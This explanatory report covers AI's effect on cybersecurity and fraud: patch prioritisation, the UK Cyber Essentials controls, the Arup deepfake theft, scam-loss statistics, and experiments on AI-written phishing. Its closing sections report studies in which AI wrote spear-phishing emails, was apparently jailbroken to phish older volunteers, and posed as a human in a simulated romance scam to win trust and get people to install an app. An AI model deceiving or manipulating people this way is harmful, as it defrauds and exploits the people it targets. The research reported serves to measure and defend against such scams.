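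Exploitation has probably grown, though by less than the number of published flaws. Twice as many exploited flaws would not mean twice as many victims, because a gang with one reliable exploit and a long list of targets doesn't need a second exploit. The number of victims depends more on how many organisations run unpatched software and how many attackers are looking for them.

### Choosing what to patch first

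Large organisations cannot install every update at once, so they must decide which to install first. Many start with the severity score, a number from 0 to 10 for how much harm a flaw could do. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends looking instead at whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, and how much the business depends on that system.

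The difference in workload can be large. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 unpatched flaws and can fix 50 a month. If half have a high or critical score, it needs ten months to deal with those alone, and many may be on machines that no outsider can reach. If 60 of the 1,000 are on systems connected to the internet, it can fix those first in little more than a month. (The hospital's numbers are invented.)

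CISA turned this approach into a rule for US federal agencies in June. Cornelißen summarises its four questions:

- Can someone reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or full control?

The deadline depends on the answers. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an intruder has already got in.

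CISA's list of exploited flaws is not enough by itself. VulnCheck saw attacks on eight OpenEMR vulnerabilities, none of which was on the list. A clinic that waited for a listing would still have been waiting after 23 days of attacks. It would have seen the risk straight away by asking whether its system could be reached from the internet. Letting staff reach the records only through a protected connection would also have given it more time to update.

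In May, Anthropic advised defenders to update faster, but also to use secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs. It noted that these controls work "without depending on any single patch landing in time". This is the main reason that the growth in vulnerabilities doesn't refute claim 4, that existing defences would stop much of the harm. The controls help least on systems that have to accept connections from strangers, such as public websites.

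### The dispute over who gains

Nobody in the main dispute over the offence-defence balance expects the next few years to be easy, but they disagree about what will happen afterwards and who will benefit.

Schneier is the most hopeful about the long run. In October 2025, he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI could tip the balance completely towards attackers. They also described a possible way out, in which AI would first make researchers more productive, then become a routine part of writing software, and eventually let networks find and repair their own flaws, though they called all of this speculation.

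By spring 2026, writing alone, Schneier had become more confident. His main argument is that repairs are permanent, so no future attacker can use the 271 flaws that Mozilla removed from Firefox. If developers run the best available models on their code before release, attackers with the same models will find little left. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, in Schneier on Security, lists what this depends on, including whether AI learns to write reliable patches, how fast customers install them, and what happens to old devices that nobody can patch.

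Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who has worked on cybersecurity in the White House, is more worried about the period before that. His July 2026 *Lawfare* essay distinguishes attacks that depend on deception, such as a spy hiding in a network for months, from attacks that depend on the same flaw existing in thousands of places. The second kind dominated around 2000. In January 2003, a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer scanned over 90% of the internet in under ten minutes, and the investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week. He cites an estimate that such programs cost over $250 billion between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars.

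Healey expects AI to bring those conditions back, because it finds flaws faster than anyone can patch them. He thinks AI will protect the best-funded 1% of defenders and the customers of large technology platforms, but leave out much industrial equipment, old hospital devices and home routers. He writes that the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation is down to three hours. That may be true of some flaws, but VulnCheck's median is 80 days, so some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. His history also offers some hope, since the earlier wave receded partly because Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features for two months and retrained 8,500 employees to write safer code.

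Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think the usual debate is about the wrong organisations. Google can adopt a new defensive technique within months, but most companies are what they call "trailing-edge organizations", with old software, few security staff and slow updates. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, the deadline in the Cyber Essentials scheme. Such companies used to be safe because they weren't worth an attacker's time, and Murphy and Stone, like Manheim, expect AI to change that. AI also shortens the time before an exploit appears, so a slow company that catches up with today's best practice may still be too late.

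### A model that fits both views

A small model shows that Schneier's view is compatible with Murphy and Stone's. It extends an idea that Murphy and Stone take from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2019 that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later.

Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that the attacker and the developer each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The attacker finds 100 × p flaws. The developer also finds a share p of those and issues patches. If an organisation installs a share f of the patches, the number of flaws an attacker can still use against it is:

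usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − f × p)

| Chance of finding each flaw | Organisation that installs every patch | Organisation that installs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

The two organisations in the model differ only in how quickly they install fixes. As the tools improve, the prompt organisation goes through a dangerous period and then becomes very safe. The slow one starts with almost the same risk, but its risk keeps rising and never comes down. The prompt organisation's results match the future Schneier describes, and the slow one's match the future Murphy and Stone describe.

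The model is too simple. Real software keeps changing, and each new feature can bring new flaws. Attackers and defenders also don't search independently, since people using similar AI models tend to find the same bugs. This overlap helps organisations that patch promptly, but not those that leave a patch uninstalled, and attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

### Evidence that would decide it

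Each prediction would leave different traces:

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier: defenders gain in the long run | Better models find fewer serious flaws in each new version of well-maintained software | Each new model finds hundreds more, year after year |
| Healey: mass exploitation returns | Single flaws repeatedly let attackers into thousands of organisations within days | Published flaws multiply but large waves of break-ins stay rare |
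| Murphy and Stone: slow organisations lose | Break-ins rise at slow updaters and fall at fast ones in the same industry | Both groups become safer together |

Mozilla's 271 fixes can't settle the first question, which depends mainly on how many flaws the next few models find in the repaired browser. Verizon found that a growing share of breaches begin with a software vulnerability, which gives Healey some support, but in early November the NCSC had not yet seen the rise in exploitation it expected.

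Murphy and Stone's prediction would be the easiest to test, since insurers and regulators could compare break-ins with the time each organisation takes to install updates. It could also fail because organisations get better at patching. For example, a small clinic could switch to software that its supplier runs and updates, which would give it the supplier's patching speed without hiring anyone. But the clinic would then depend on that supplier, as thousands of clinics depended on Change Healthcare.

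## Cyber Essentials: five basic controls and the evidence for them

Cyber Essentials is a certification scheme that the British government launched in 2014 to protect organisations of any size from common attacks over the internet. It is the source of the two-week deadline for security updates, which most British businesses have no policy of meeting. Because the scheme defines basic defence as a fixed list of controls with a price, it is a useful test of claim 4, that existing defences would stop much of the harm.

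### What an organisation has to do

The current rules, in NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), require five controls:

- Firewalls filter traffic between the organisation's devices and the internet. They must block incoming connections unless somebody has approved an exception.
- Secure configuration means changing default passwords and removing accounts and programs that nobody needs.
- Security update management means installing fixes for serious flaws within 14 days of their release.
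- User access control means giving people access only to what their work requires, and checking who they are when they log in.
- Malware protection means running antivirus software, or letting devices run only approved programs.

The 14-day update deadline applies if the vendor calls a flaw critical or high-risk, if the flaw scores at least 7 out of 10 for severity, or if the vendor doesn't say how serious it is. The organisation must remove software that no longer gets updates, or cut it off from the internet. Multi-factor authentication is compulsory for cloud services, and for other systems wherever it is available. Since April, an organisation that misses the update deadline or lacks multi-factor authentication on a cloud service fails the assessment outright, according to TechRadar's *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials’ new rules*. Backups are recommended but not required.

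These rules address all three causes that Horne named for the French refrigeration attack: unsupported equipment, an open internet connection and default passwords. However, an organisation can exclude part of its network from the assessment if it separates that part from the rest and can justify the choice. A supermarket could therefore be certified for its office computers while its freezers remained exposed.

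Cyber Essentials has two levels of certificate, and both last a year. For the basic one, the organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the systems. On 3 November 2026, the government cut the price of the basic certificate by 75% for small and medium-sized businesses. They now pay £80 to £125 plus tax, which implies a full price of £320 to £500, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026).

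Take-up is growing but low. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 46,245 basic certificates and 15,185 Plus certificates in the year to June 2026. Nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals, so only about 12,000 went to new organisations. Britain has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of those businesses are tiny. According to Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), about 31% of large private businesses had a certificate in 2023, compared with 13% of medium-sized ones, 4% of small ones and 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. Many more businesses follow the rules, or believe they do, without a certificate. In a government survey that year, a fifth of businesses said they had all five controls.

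### How many attacks the controls could stop

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, tested the controls on paper. The researchers drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 added to the CVE catalogue over two years, and checked them against the systems of four small firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific firm, a web developer and a hotel business. Of the 200, 137 applied to at least one firm. The researchers then judged whether the five controls would have protected the firms against each one.

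| Result | Vulnerabilities | Share of the 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

Of the 40 partly mitigated flaws, 38 were classed that way because the firm had to wait for a supplier's patch. A rise in zero-days found with AI would weaken this part of the result most.

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that the controls fully mitigated 131 of the 200 vulnerabilities, or about 66%. The government's evaluation quotes a higher figure of 99% from the same research, which seems to include vulnerabilities that the controls only partly mitigated.

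Such and colleagues acknowledge that even the lower figure applies to a firm that follows the rules almost perfectly. They also left out phishing and targeted attacks. They counted flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw that criminals use every day had the same weight as one nobody has ever used.

Badva and colleagues instead studied real attacks. A security company gave them reports on 50 breaches at its clients, 45 of which were detailed enough to use. For each one they drew a fault tree, a diagram that links every step of the breach to the conditions that made it possible, and marked where a control could have stopped the attack. The five controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the start. Once an intruder was inside, the victims also needed measures outside the scheme, such as backups, monitoring and staff training.

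This is better evidence about how intruders get in, but it relies on hindsight. A researcher who knows which route an intruder took can look for a control that blocks it, but an intruder who found that route blocked might have tried another. The sample also contains only successful breaches, so it cannot show how often the controls work.

### Do certified organisations make 92% fewer insurance claims?

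Organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get free cyber insurance with their certificate. The NCSC, citing the insurance provider's data, says certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim than others. In a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK cybersecurity minister said this could "prove" that the scheme improves security.

It doesn't prove that, because the organisations that choose to certify may differ from the rest in ways that affect their claims (selection bias). A firm whose manager worries about security is more likely to apply for a certificate, and would probably have fewer break-ins than other firms even without one.

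Selection alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 firms a year, careless firms make 20, and certification changes neither rate. If every certified firm is careful and 60% of uncertified firms are careless, uncertified firms make 12.4 claims per 1,000 and certified firms make 1, which is 92% fewer.

That example works only if careless firms claim 20 times as often as careful ones, which is a large difference. Under the milder assumption that certified firms would have claimed a fifth as often as the others even without the controls, the controls would still have cut their claims by 60%.

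The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In the government's evaluation, 35% of organisations said they first got a certificate mainly because a government contract required it, which was the most common main reason. These organisations may not be especially careful, and their work may make them more attractive targets.

Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks. The free policy covers only £25,000, so a firm with better insurance elsewhere may claim on that instead. An earlier comparison of organisations that held the same policy, based on claims in 2022, found 80% fewer claims among the certified ones. It controlled for the policy but not for how careful the firms were.

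The government's own evaluation doesn't settle the matter. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that had never held one. It did not try to count attacks, because they are infrequent and victims often don't disclose them. It considered following organisations from before certification until at least a year afterwards, but chose to compare the two groups because that was quicker. It could not match the groups in detail. The results are mostly opinions. For example, 82% of the scheme's users were confident that the controls had improved their protection.

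Selection bias is more plausible because users said they would have adopted most of the controls without the scheme. They rated how fully they would have adopted each one, and the average scores ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If they were right, the certificate changed little for them, although the controls may still have protected them. Pye Tait suspects that some users overestimated themselves. One large business said that without Cyber Essentials, nobody would have been monitoring its 500 to 600 machines that were near the end of their supported lives.

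One of Britain's largest wealth managers asked its more than 2,800 partner firms to get the Plus certificate. Incidents fell by around 80%, according to the NCSC. Self-selection is less of a concern in this case, because most of these firms presumably acted at the request of a powerful partner rather than because they were unusually careful. But the NCSC mentions no comparison group in its summary, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall.

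### A trial that would remove the bias

The government could test whether certification reduces attacks by holding a lottery. It could offer free certification to a random half of, say, 20,000 uncertified small firms, and give all 20,000 the same insurance policy so that both groups have the same reason to report an attack. After a year, it would compare the attacks reported by the two groups. Firms that turned down the offer would still count in the group that received it, because leaving them out would bring back selection bias.

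If the offer raises take-up by 30 percentage points and certification cuts the yearly rate of serious incidents from 5% to 2%, the average rate would be 4.1% in the group with the offer and 5% in the other group. Dividing the 0.9-point gap by the 30% of firms that got certified because of the offer gives the effect of certification, 3 points. A trial of this size would have about an 85% chance of detecting that effect.

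The new subsidies would make this easy to set up. More than 230 companies that have signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge can refer their suppliers for free certification, and some suppliers will also get an adviser. If there are more suppliers than advisers, assigning the advisers at random would be fair and would also produce the missing evidence.

### The evidence for multi-factor authentication

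The evidence is stronger for multi-factor authentication, one of the scheme's requirements. Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity (*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, 2023). They compared how common multi-factor authentication was among compromised accounts and among the others. They estimated that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked.

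In an invented example of such a comparison, 40% of ordinary accounts use the extra login step but only 0.5% of compromised accounts do. An account with the extra step would then be about 99% less likely to be compromised than one without it.

Selection bias is a smaller worry here. Companies that turn on multi-factor authentication are probably more careful in other ways, but that care alone is unlikely to explain why they have a hundredth of the risk. The result for leaked passwords is especially useful because the attacker could already have had the password whether or not the account had a second check.

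The study is three years old, and attackers have since changed their methods. CyberSmart's *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review* (2026), citing Verizon's latest data, reports that software vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in, for the first time in 19 years. Multi-factor authentication doesn't protect against a vulnerability that lets an intruder bypass the login.

### What gets past each control

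| Control | What can still get past it | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Attacks on systems that must accept strangers, such as public websites | Attackers can find and test exposed systems faster |
| Secure configuration | Flaws in software that the organisation needs | Attackers search more thoroughly for mistakes, but still can't use a service that the owner has removed |
| Security updates | Zero-days, and exploits that appear before the organisation installs the patch | Attackers find flaws sooner and can turn a patch into an exploit within hours |
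| Access control | Fake login pages that pass a one-time code to the real site, and callers who deceive the help desk | Convincing messages and calls become cheaper |
| Malware protection | Unfamiliar malware, and intruders who use the system's own tools | Attackers can rewrite malware quickly to avoid recognition |

Of the five controls, AI probably weakens the update rule most. The NCSC considers the 14-day deadline reasonable and thinks a shorter one might be impractical, but the first attacks on the OpenEMR flaws came the day after they were published. The agency also expects a "patch wave", a rush of security updates as AI finds more flaws, so organisations will have more to install in the same 14 days.

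Access control is easier to improve. A passkey is a login method that stores a secret key on the user's device. It works only with the genuine website, so a fake page cannot collect anything useful. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the NCSC now recommends passkeys in place of passwords.

The scheme is not meant to stop advanced, targeted attacks, which is a serious limit for a utility of interest to foreign states. But even states often use easy ways in. According to Hinton, the NCSC found that recent state-backed incidents mostly involved known vulnerabilities.

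### A year's costs at a small hospital

The break-even point for basic defence depends on three numbers: what the controls cost, how much damage an attack does, and how far the controls reduce the chance of one. The controls pay for themselves if the yearly chance of an attack is higher than:

break-even chance = cost of controls ÷ (reduction in risk × damage)

For a medium-sized organisation, such as a private hospital with 200 staff, Pye Tait Consulting gives an average cost of £6,267, including both the certificate and the work of meeting the rules. The government puts the average cost of a significant attack at £195,000. If the controls cut the risk by 60%, the figure from the milder assumption about selection bias, the hospital breaks even when its chance of a significant attack without them is 6,267 ÷ (0.6 × 195,000), or about 5.4% a year.

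The hospital's chance of such an attack is hard to know. Muncaster cites a survey of 500 smaller British businesses by the security company ESET, in which 49% had suffered an incident in the past year. If the hospital faces the same rate, the controls pay for themselves as long as at least one incident in nine costs as much as the government's average. Many incidents cost much less than that, so it is less certain that the controls would pay for themselves.

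A hospital's costs may also be higher than the average. Old scanners and an unsupported records server could raise them to, say, £20,000 a year, which would increase the break-even chance to 17%. The next table first assumes a 10% chance of an attack without the controls, then assumes that AI doubles it to 20%.

| Situation | Expected loss without controls | Expected loss with controls | Cost of controls | Net gain |
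|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average equipment, 10% chance | £19,500 | £7,800 | £6,267 | £5,433 |
| Old equipment, 10% chance | £19,500 | £7,800 | £20,000 | −£8,300 |
| Old equipment, 20% chance | £39,000 | £15,600 | £20,000 | £3,400 |
| Old equipment, 20% chance, controls cut risk by only 45% | £39,000 | £21,450 | £20,000 | −£2,450 |

AI therefore makes the controls a better investment if it only makes attacks more frequent. But if it also helps attackers get past the controls, they may save the hospital less than the £20,000 they cost, even though its risk has risen.

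The calculation leaves out harm to patients, and the £195,000 is an average across all kinds of business. If the total damage to the hospital and its patients were £1 million, the controls would be worth £20,000 at any chance above 3.3%. The calculation also leaves out backups, which could make the damage much smaller.

### Why organisations don't buy protection that pays

The hospital's managers may look only at the hospital's own loss, which can be much smaller than the total damage. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from a cyberattack in 2025, while the Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion. If both figures are right, the company bore about a tenth of the damage. Hinton mentions a haulage firm that lost £390,000 in the first month and could not have prevented this by securing its own computers.

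Customers could correct this by requiring their suppliers to have a certificate, but the evidence conflicts on whether they do. In the 2023 survey, users said a third of their recent contracts had required one. Muncaster reports a more recent government finding that none of the past year's applicants applied because a customer had asked them to.

Many small firms also have nobody to do the work. Computer Weekly blames the security industry for neglecting these firms, which leaves them thinking security is too complex. Others don't see a problem. In the government's evaluation, organisations that had never had a certificate rated their worry about an attack at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8 among the scheme's users. They were about as confident in their security as the users, although 72% of them followed no recognised security standard.

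It is tempting to put off replacing old equipment that still works, because replacement costs money now and the attack it would prevent might never come. NCSC's *Cyber chief* calls the result "tech on the cheap" and warns that AI will find the weaknesses it has left. Many small water utilities can't afford the work at all.

The new discount covers only a small part of the cost. It saves a medium-sized organisation at most £375 of an average £6,267, or 6%, and saves the smallest firms £240 of an average £1,894. Most of the cost comes from doing the work, so the free advisers may help more than the cheaper certificate, but the government is offering them only to selected suppliers.

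## Scams that use AI: the Arup deepfake call and the national loss figures

In January 2024, criminals stole HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from the British engineering firm Arup, apparently without breaking into any of its computers. They used a video call with deepfakes of colleagues to persuade an employee in Hong Kong to send the money. The five Cyber Essentials controls offer little protection against this kind of fraud, but a payment check does protect against it.

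### The call and the transfers

The employee, who worked in the finance department, received a message about a "confidential transaction" that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with several people who looked and sounded like colleagues. Baron Chan, a police superintendent, said the criminals had impersonated everyone on the call except the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). They had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used it to make deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice. The lawyer Ed Holmes mentions only one deepfake, of the finance chief, so the number of faked colleagues is less certain than the amount lost.

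The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts in Hong Kong. Fortune (2024) reports that he realised it was a scam after checking with the head office in Britain, and that about a week passed between the first contact and the start of the company's inquiry. Police received a report on 29 January and, according to the South China Morning Post, called the scam the first of its kind in the city. Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* also reports Arup's assurance that its internal systems had remained secure.

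### The check that would have stopped it

The employee uncovered the fraud by contacting head office, and doing so before paying would probably have prevented it. An accountant interviewed for Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) describes a routine check at her employer, where a different member of staff has to call the company being paid to confirm the payment details it gave. The equivalent at Arup would have been for a colleague to call the finance chief on a number from the staff directory. Even a check after the first transfer would have saved most of the money, since the transfers averaged about $1.7 million.

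Calling the real person's number to confirm a request for money works even if nobody recognises the deepfake, because the call reaches the real person unless the criminals have also taken over the phone line. A video call arranged by the person asking for money used to be fairly good evidence of who was asking, but AI has made it unreliable.

The check is also cheap. Suppose that a firm makes 200 large transfers a year, and that confirming each one takes 15 minutes of staff time at $50 an hour. The yearly cost is $2,500. If the check always works, it pays for itself as long as the firm's chance of losing $25.6 million is above about 0.01% a year. (The firm's numbers are invented.)

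Getting people to make this check is difficult. The criminals called the transaction confidential, which gave the employee a reason not to ask anyone, and a junior person may hesitate to question a finance chief. The check is therefore more reliable if the payment system holds large transfers until a second person confirms them. That person has to make a separate call, because someone who only joined the video meeting could be fooled too.

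### What the FBI counts

The largest set of American figures is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it refers to AI.

| | All complaints | AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) |
| Losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Mean loss | $20,699 | $39,946 |
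| Share that are investment fraud | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Mean loss in investment fraud | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Mean loss in everything else | $13,100 | $14,500 |

The label misses victims who didn't notice the AI or didn't mention it. It could also include someone who paid for a fake "AI trading" program, even if the scam used no AI.

The undercount is probably the much larger error. The FBI reports that victims of investment fraud linked only $632 million of their more than $8 billion in losses to AI, and concludes that many don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't show this, because it would also exist if most scammers didn't use AI. Better evidence comes from people who have worked in the scam industry. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people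 as forced labour. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from such operations, mostly trafficking survivors. From late 2024 they asked about AI in more detail, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Yet American victims mentioned AI in only 6% of their complaints about investment fraud.

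The interviewees were not a random sample, but their accounts make it hard to believe that AI played a part in only 6% of these scams. If it played some part in all cryptocurrency investment fraud, the AI-related total would be at least eight times the reported $893 million. Even that total would not measure the harm AI caused, because many of the victims might have lost their money anyway. Similar groups ran the same kind of scam with scripts and human translators before ChatGPT existed.

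The yearly totals don't show a sudden effect of AI either. Reported losses rose by 64% in 2021 and by 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They rose by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but the totals don't separate its effect from those of cryptocurrency, the pandemic or people's willingness to report.

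### Why the higher average loss proves little

The mean loss in AI-related complaints is nearly twice the overall mean, mostly because these complaints involve a different mix of crimes. Investment fraud costs victims far more than other internet crime, and it makes up almost a fifth of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. The higher mean is therefore weak evidence that AI makes scams more damaging.

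The effect of this mix is easy to estimate. If investment fraud made up the usual 7.2% of AI-related complaints, and the mean losses within each group stayed the same, the overall AI mean would be:

0.072 × $145,100 + 0.928 × $14,500 ≈ $24,000

That is about $3,300 above the mean for all complaints, whereas the original gap was about $19,200, so the mix of crimes accounts for roughly five-sixths of the gap. The estimate is rough because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime omits about 40% of the AI-related complaints and a quarter of all complaints.

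AI may not explain the rest of the gap. Someone who has lost their savings may investigate more thoroughly and write a longer complaint than someone who has lost $200. Scammers may also save their best tools for rich targets. To show that AI raised the losses, a researcher would need to compare similar victims, some of whom scammers approached using AI and some without it.

The Arup fraud belongs to a category the FBI calls business email compromise, in which criminals trick an organisation into sending a payment. American victims filed 24,768 such complaints in 2025 and lost $3.05 billion. Only 135 of the complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $30 million, not much more than Arup lost in a week. Even if the true number of AI cases is many times higher, this kind of fraud was profitable without deepfakes. Gallup's researchers heard about a man who was issuing his company's payroll when he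 got an email, apparently from an employee, asking him to change the account for that employee's wages. He was busy and did it immediately. The scam needed no deepfake, and a call to the employee would have stopped it.

### What Gallup found by asking the public

Surveys can reach victims who never report the crime. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026 for the Stop Scams Alliance, with funding from banks, phone companies and technology firms. It counted people who had been deceived into losing money in 2025, but excluded identity theft and card fraud unless the criminal had tricked the victim personally.

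About 6% of adults, or 15 million people, said this had happened to them. Gallup estimated the total loss by multiplying the adult population by the share of victims and their mean loss:

267 million × 5.8% × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

The mean is very uncertain because a few large losses strongly affect it. Half of the victims lost $500 or less, while some lost tens of thousands. Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The estimate is conservative in one respect, because each person described only the most expensive scam in their household.

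Much of the difference between the survey's total and the FBI's comes from who reports. Only 13% of the scams in the survey were reported to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer complaints, or to federal law enforcement. The share was 3% for losses under $125 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more. Official complaints miss most victims, especially those with small losses, which helps explain why the FBI's mean is almost five times Gallup's. The totals also differ because the FBI's includes businesses and hacking. A poll described by ASIS International found similar under-reporting, with 15% of victims telling federal law enforcement.

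Gallup also asked whether the scam had involved AI or a deepfake, and 12% said yes. The sample had only 472 affected households, so sampling error alone makes anything from about 9% to 15% plausible. The figure is more than five times the FBI's 2.2%, probably in large part because Gallup asked every victim, while the FBI counts people who mentioned AI in a complaint. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect, so its figure could also be too low. Other victims may blame AI for a convincing message that a person wrote.

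If the 12% applies to the 15 million victims, about 1.8 million Americans lost money in 2025 to a scam that they think used AI, around 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI. The 12% is a share of scams, and most scams are small, so we can't conclude that AI was involved in 12% of the $68 billion.

Other national estimates vary widely. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) gives at least $42.7 billion in unrefunded losses for 2024 and says a third of adults experienced a scam that year, though many of them lost nothing. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online scams and crime cost $148 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from fraud that used AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026). The $6.3 billion appears to be scaled up from the FBI's $893 million rather than based on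 new evidence about AI. The federation started from the FBI's data, and its overall total is about seven times the FBI's. Multiplying $893 million by the same factor gives $6.3 billion.

### AI-written phishing against human-written phishing

Unlike loss figures, experiments can show whether people are more likely to fall for a message when AI wrote it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people to receive one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link.

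| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adjusted to get past spam filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% |

In this test, the uplift from AI was 42 percentage points for someone who would otherwise have sent the ordinary spam, and zero for an expert. This fits the model by Murray and colleagues, in which AI raised expected losses most steeply for phishing by amateurs.

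The tie with the experts is imprecise because each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference could be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, offering research opportunities in many subjects, while the AI looked up each person online and wrote to them individually. Experts who had researched every target might have done better. Most participants were students or others connected with universities, and they had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", which may have made them more likely to click. Clicking a link also doesn't necessarily mean losing money.

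The difference in cost is much clearer. When the researchers did the AI's work by hand for four targets, they needed about 34 minutes for each. The AI did it for about four cents. A simplified version of their economic model shows why this matters:

profit per email = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to payment × payment − cost of the email

Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate taken from legitimate marketing, and that the average payment is $136. With a 54% click rate, each email brings in about $1.73. An attacker paying someone the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour would spend $3.10 on each email and lose money, while one using AI would make a profit of about $1.69. After including the cost of building the software, the researchers estimated that an attacker would break even at about 10,000 targets. The payment rate is a guess, and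 at their lowest rate the attacker would need 54,000 targets. Either way, individually researched emails used to be worth sending only to valuable targets, and AI makes them affordable for ordinary ones. In the model of loss, attackers can make many more attempts while keeping the higher chance of success.

AI can also help the people who receive phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 363 phishing emails, and it flagged 97% of them as suspicious, including all of those written by human experts. It raised no false alarms, but they tested only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable at most offices.

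Few direct comparisons of this kind exist. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) extends the comparison to text messages, but it is a pilot study with only 25 targets.

### Older people and AI-written emails

Older Americans lose the most money to internet crime. According to the FBI, people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion in 2025, or 37% of the total. Their share of AI-related losses was 39%, so there is little reason to think from the complaints that AI scams fall more heavily on older people than other scams do.

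*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails. Of the 268 emails, 12 succeeded, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked a link.

The experiment shows that such emails can deceive some older people, but it can't show that AI made them more effective, because nobody received emails written by a person. The lower click rate also doesn't mean that older people are more careful than students, because the emails came from shared templates, without individual research, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails. Several messages arrived within days, which may also have put them on guard. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money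 in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

### Chat agents in a simulated romance scam

A romance scam can take months, unlike a phishing email, which has to work within seconds. The scammer starts a friendship or romance online, builds trust, and then introduces the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could handle the trust-building. They told participants they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, but one of the two was an AI agent. The software around the model added typing delays and small mistakes, and kept notes so the agent could refer to earlier conversations.

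Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human partner, and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% (about ten people) and the human partners 18% (about four).

A gap of six people is weak evidence that AI is better than a human scammer. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and real scammers have far more practice. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app. Participants had agreed to keep chatting, while a real target can ignore a stranger's first message. Installing a free app is also much easier to agree to than investing $50,000. Still, participants believed for a week that they were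 talking to a person, even when the AI forgot a name or introduced itself twice. The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are also far behind those available now.

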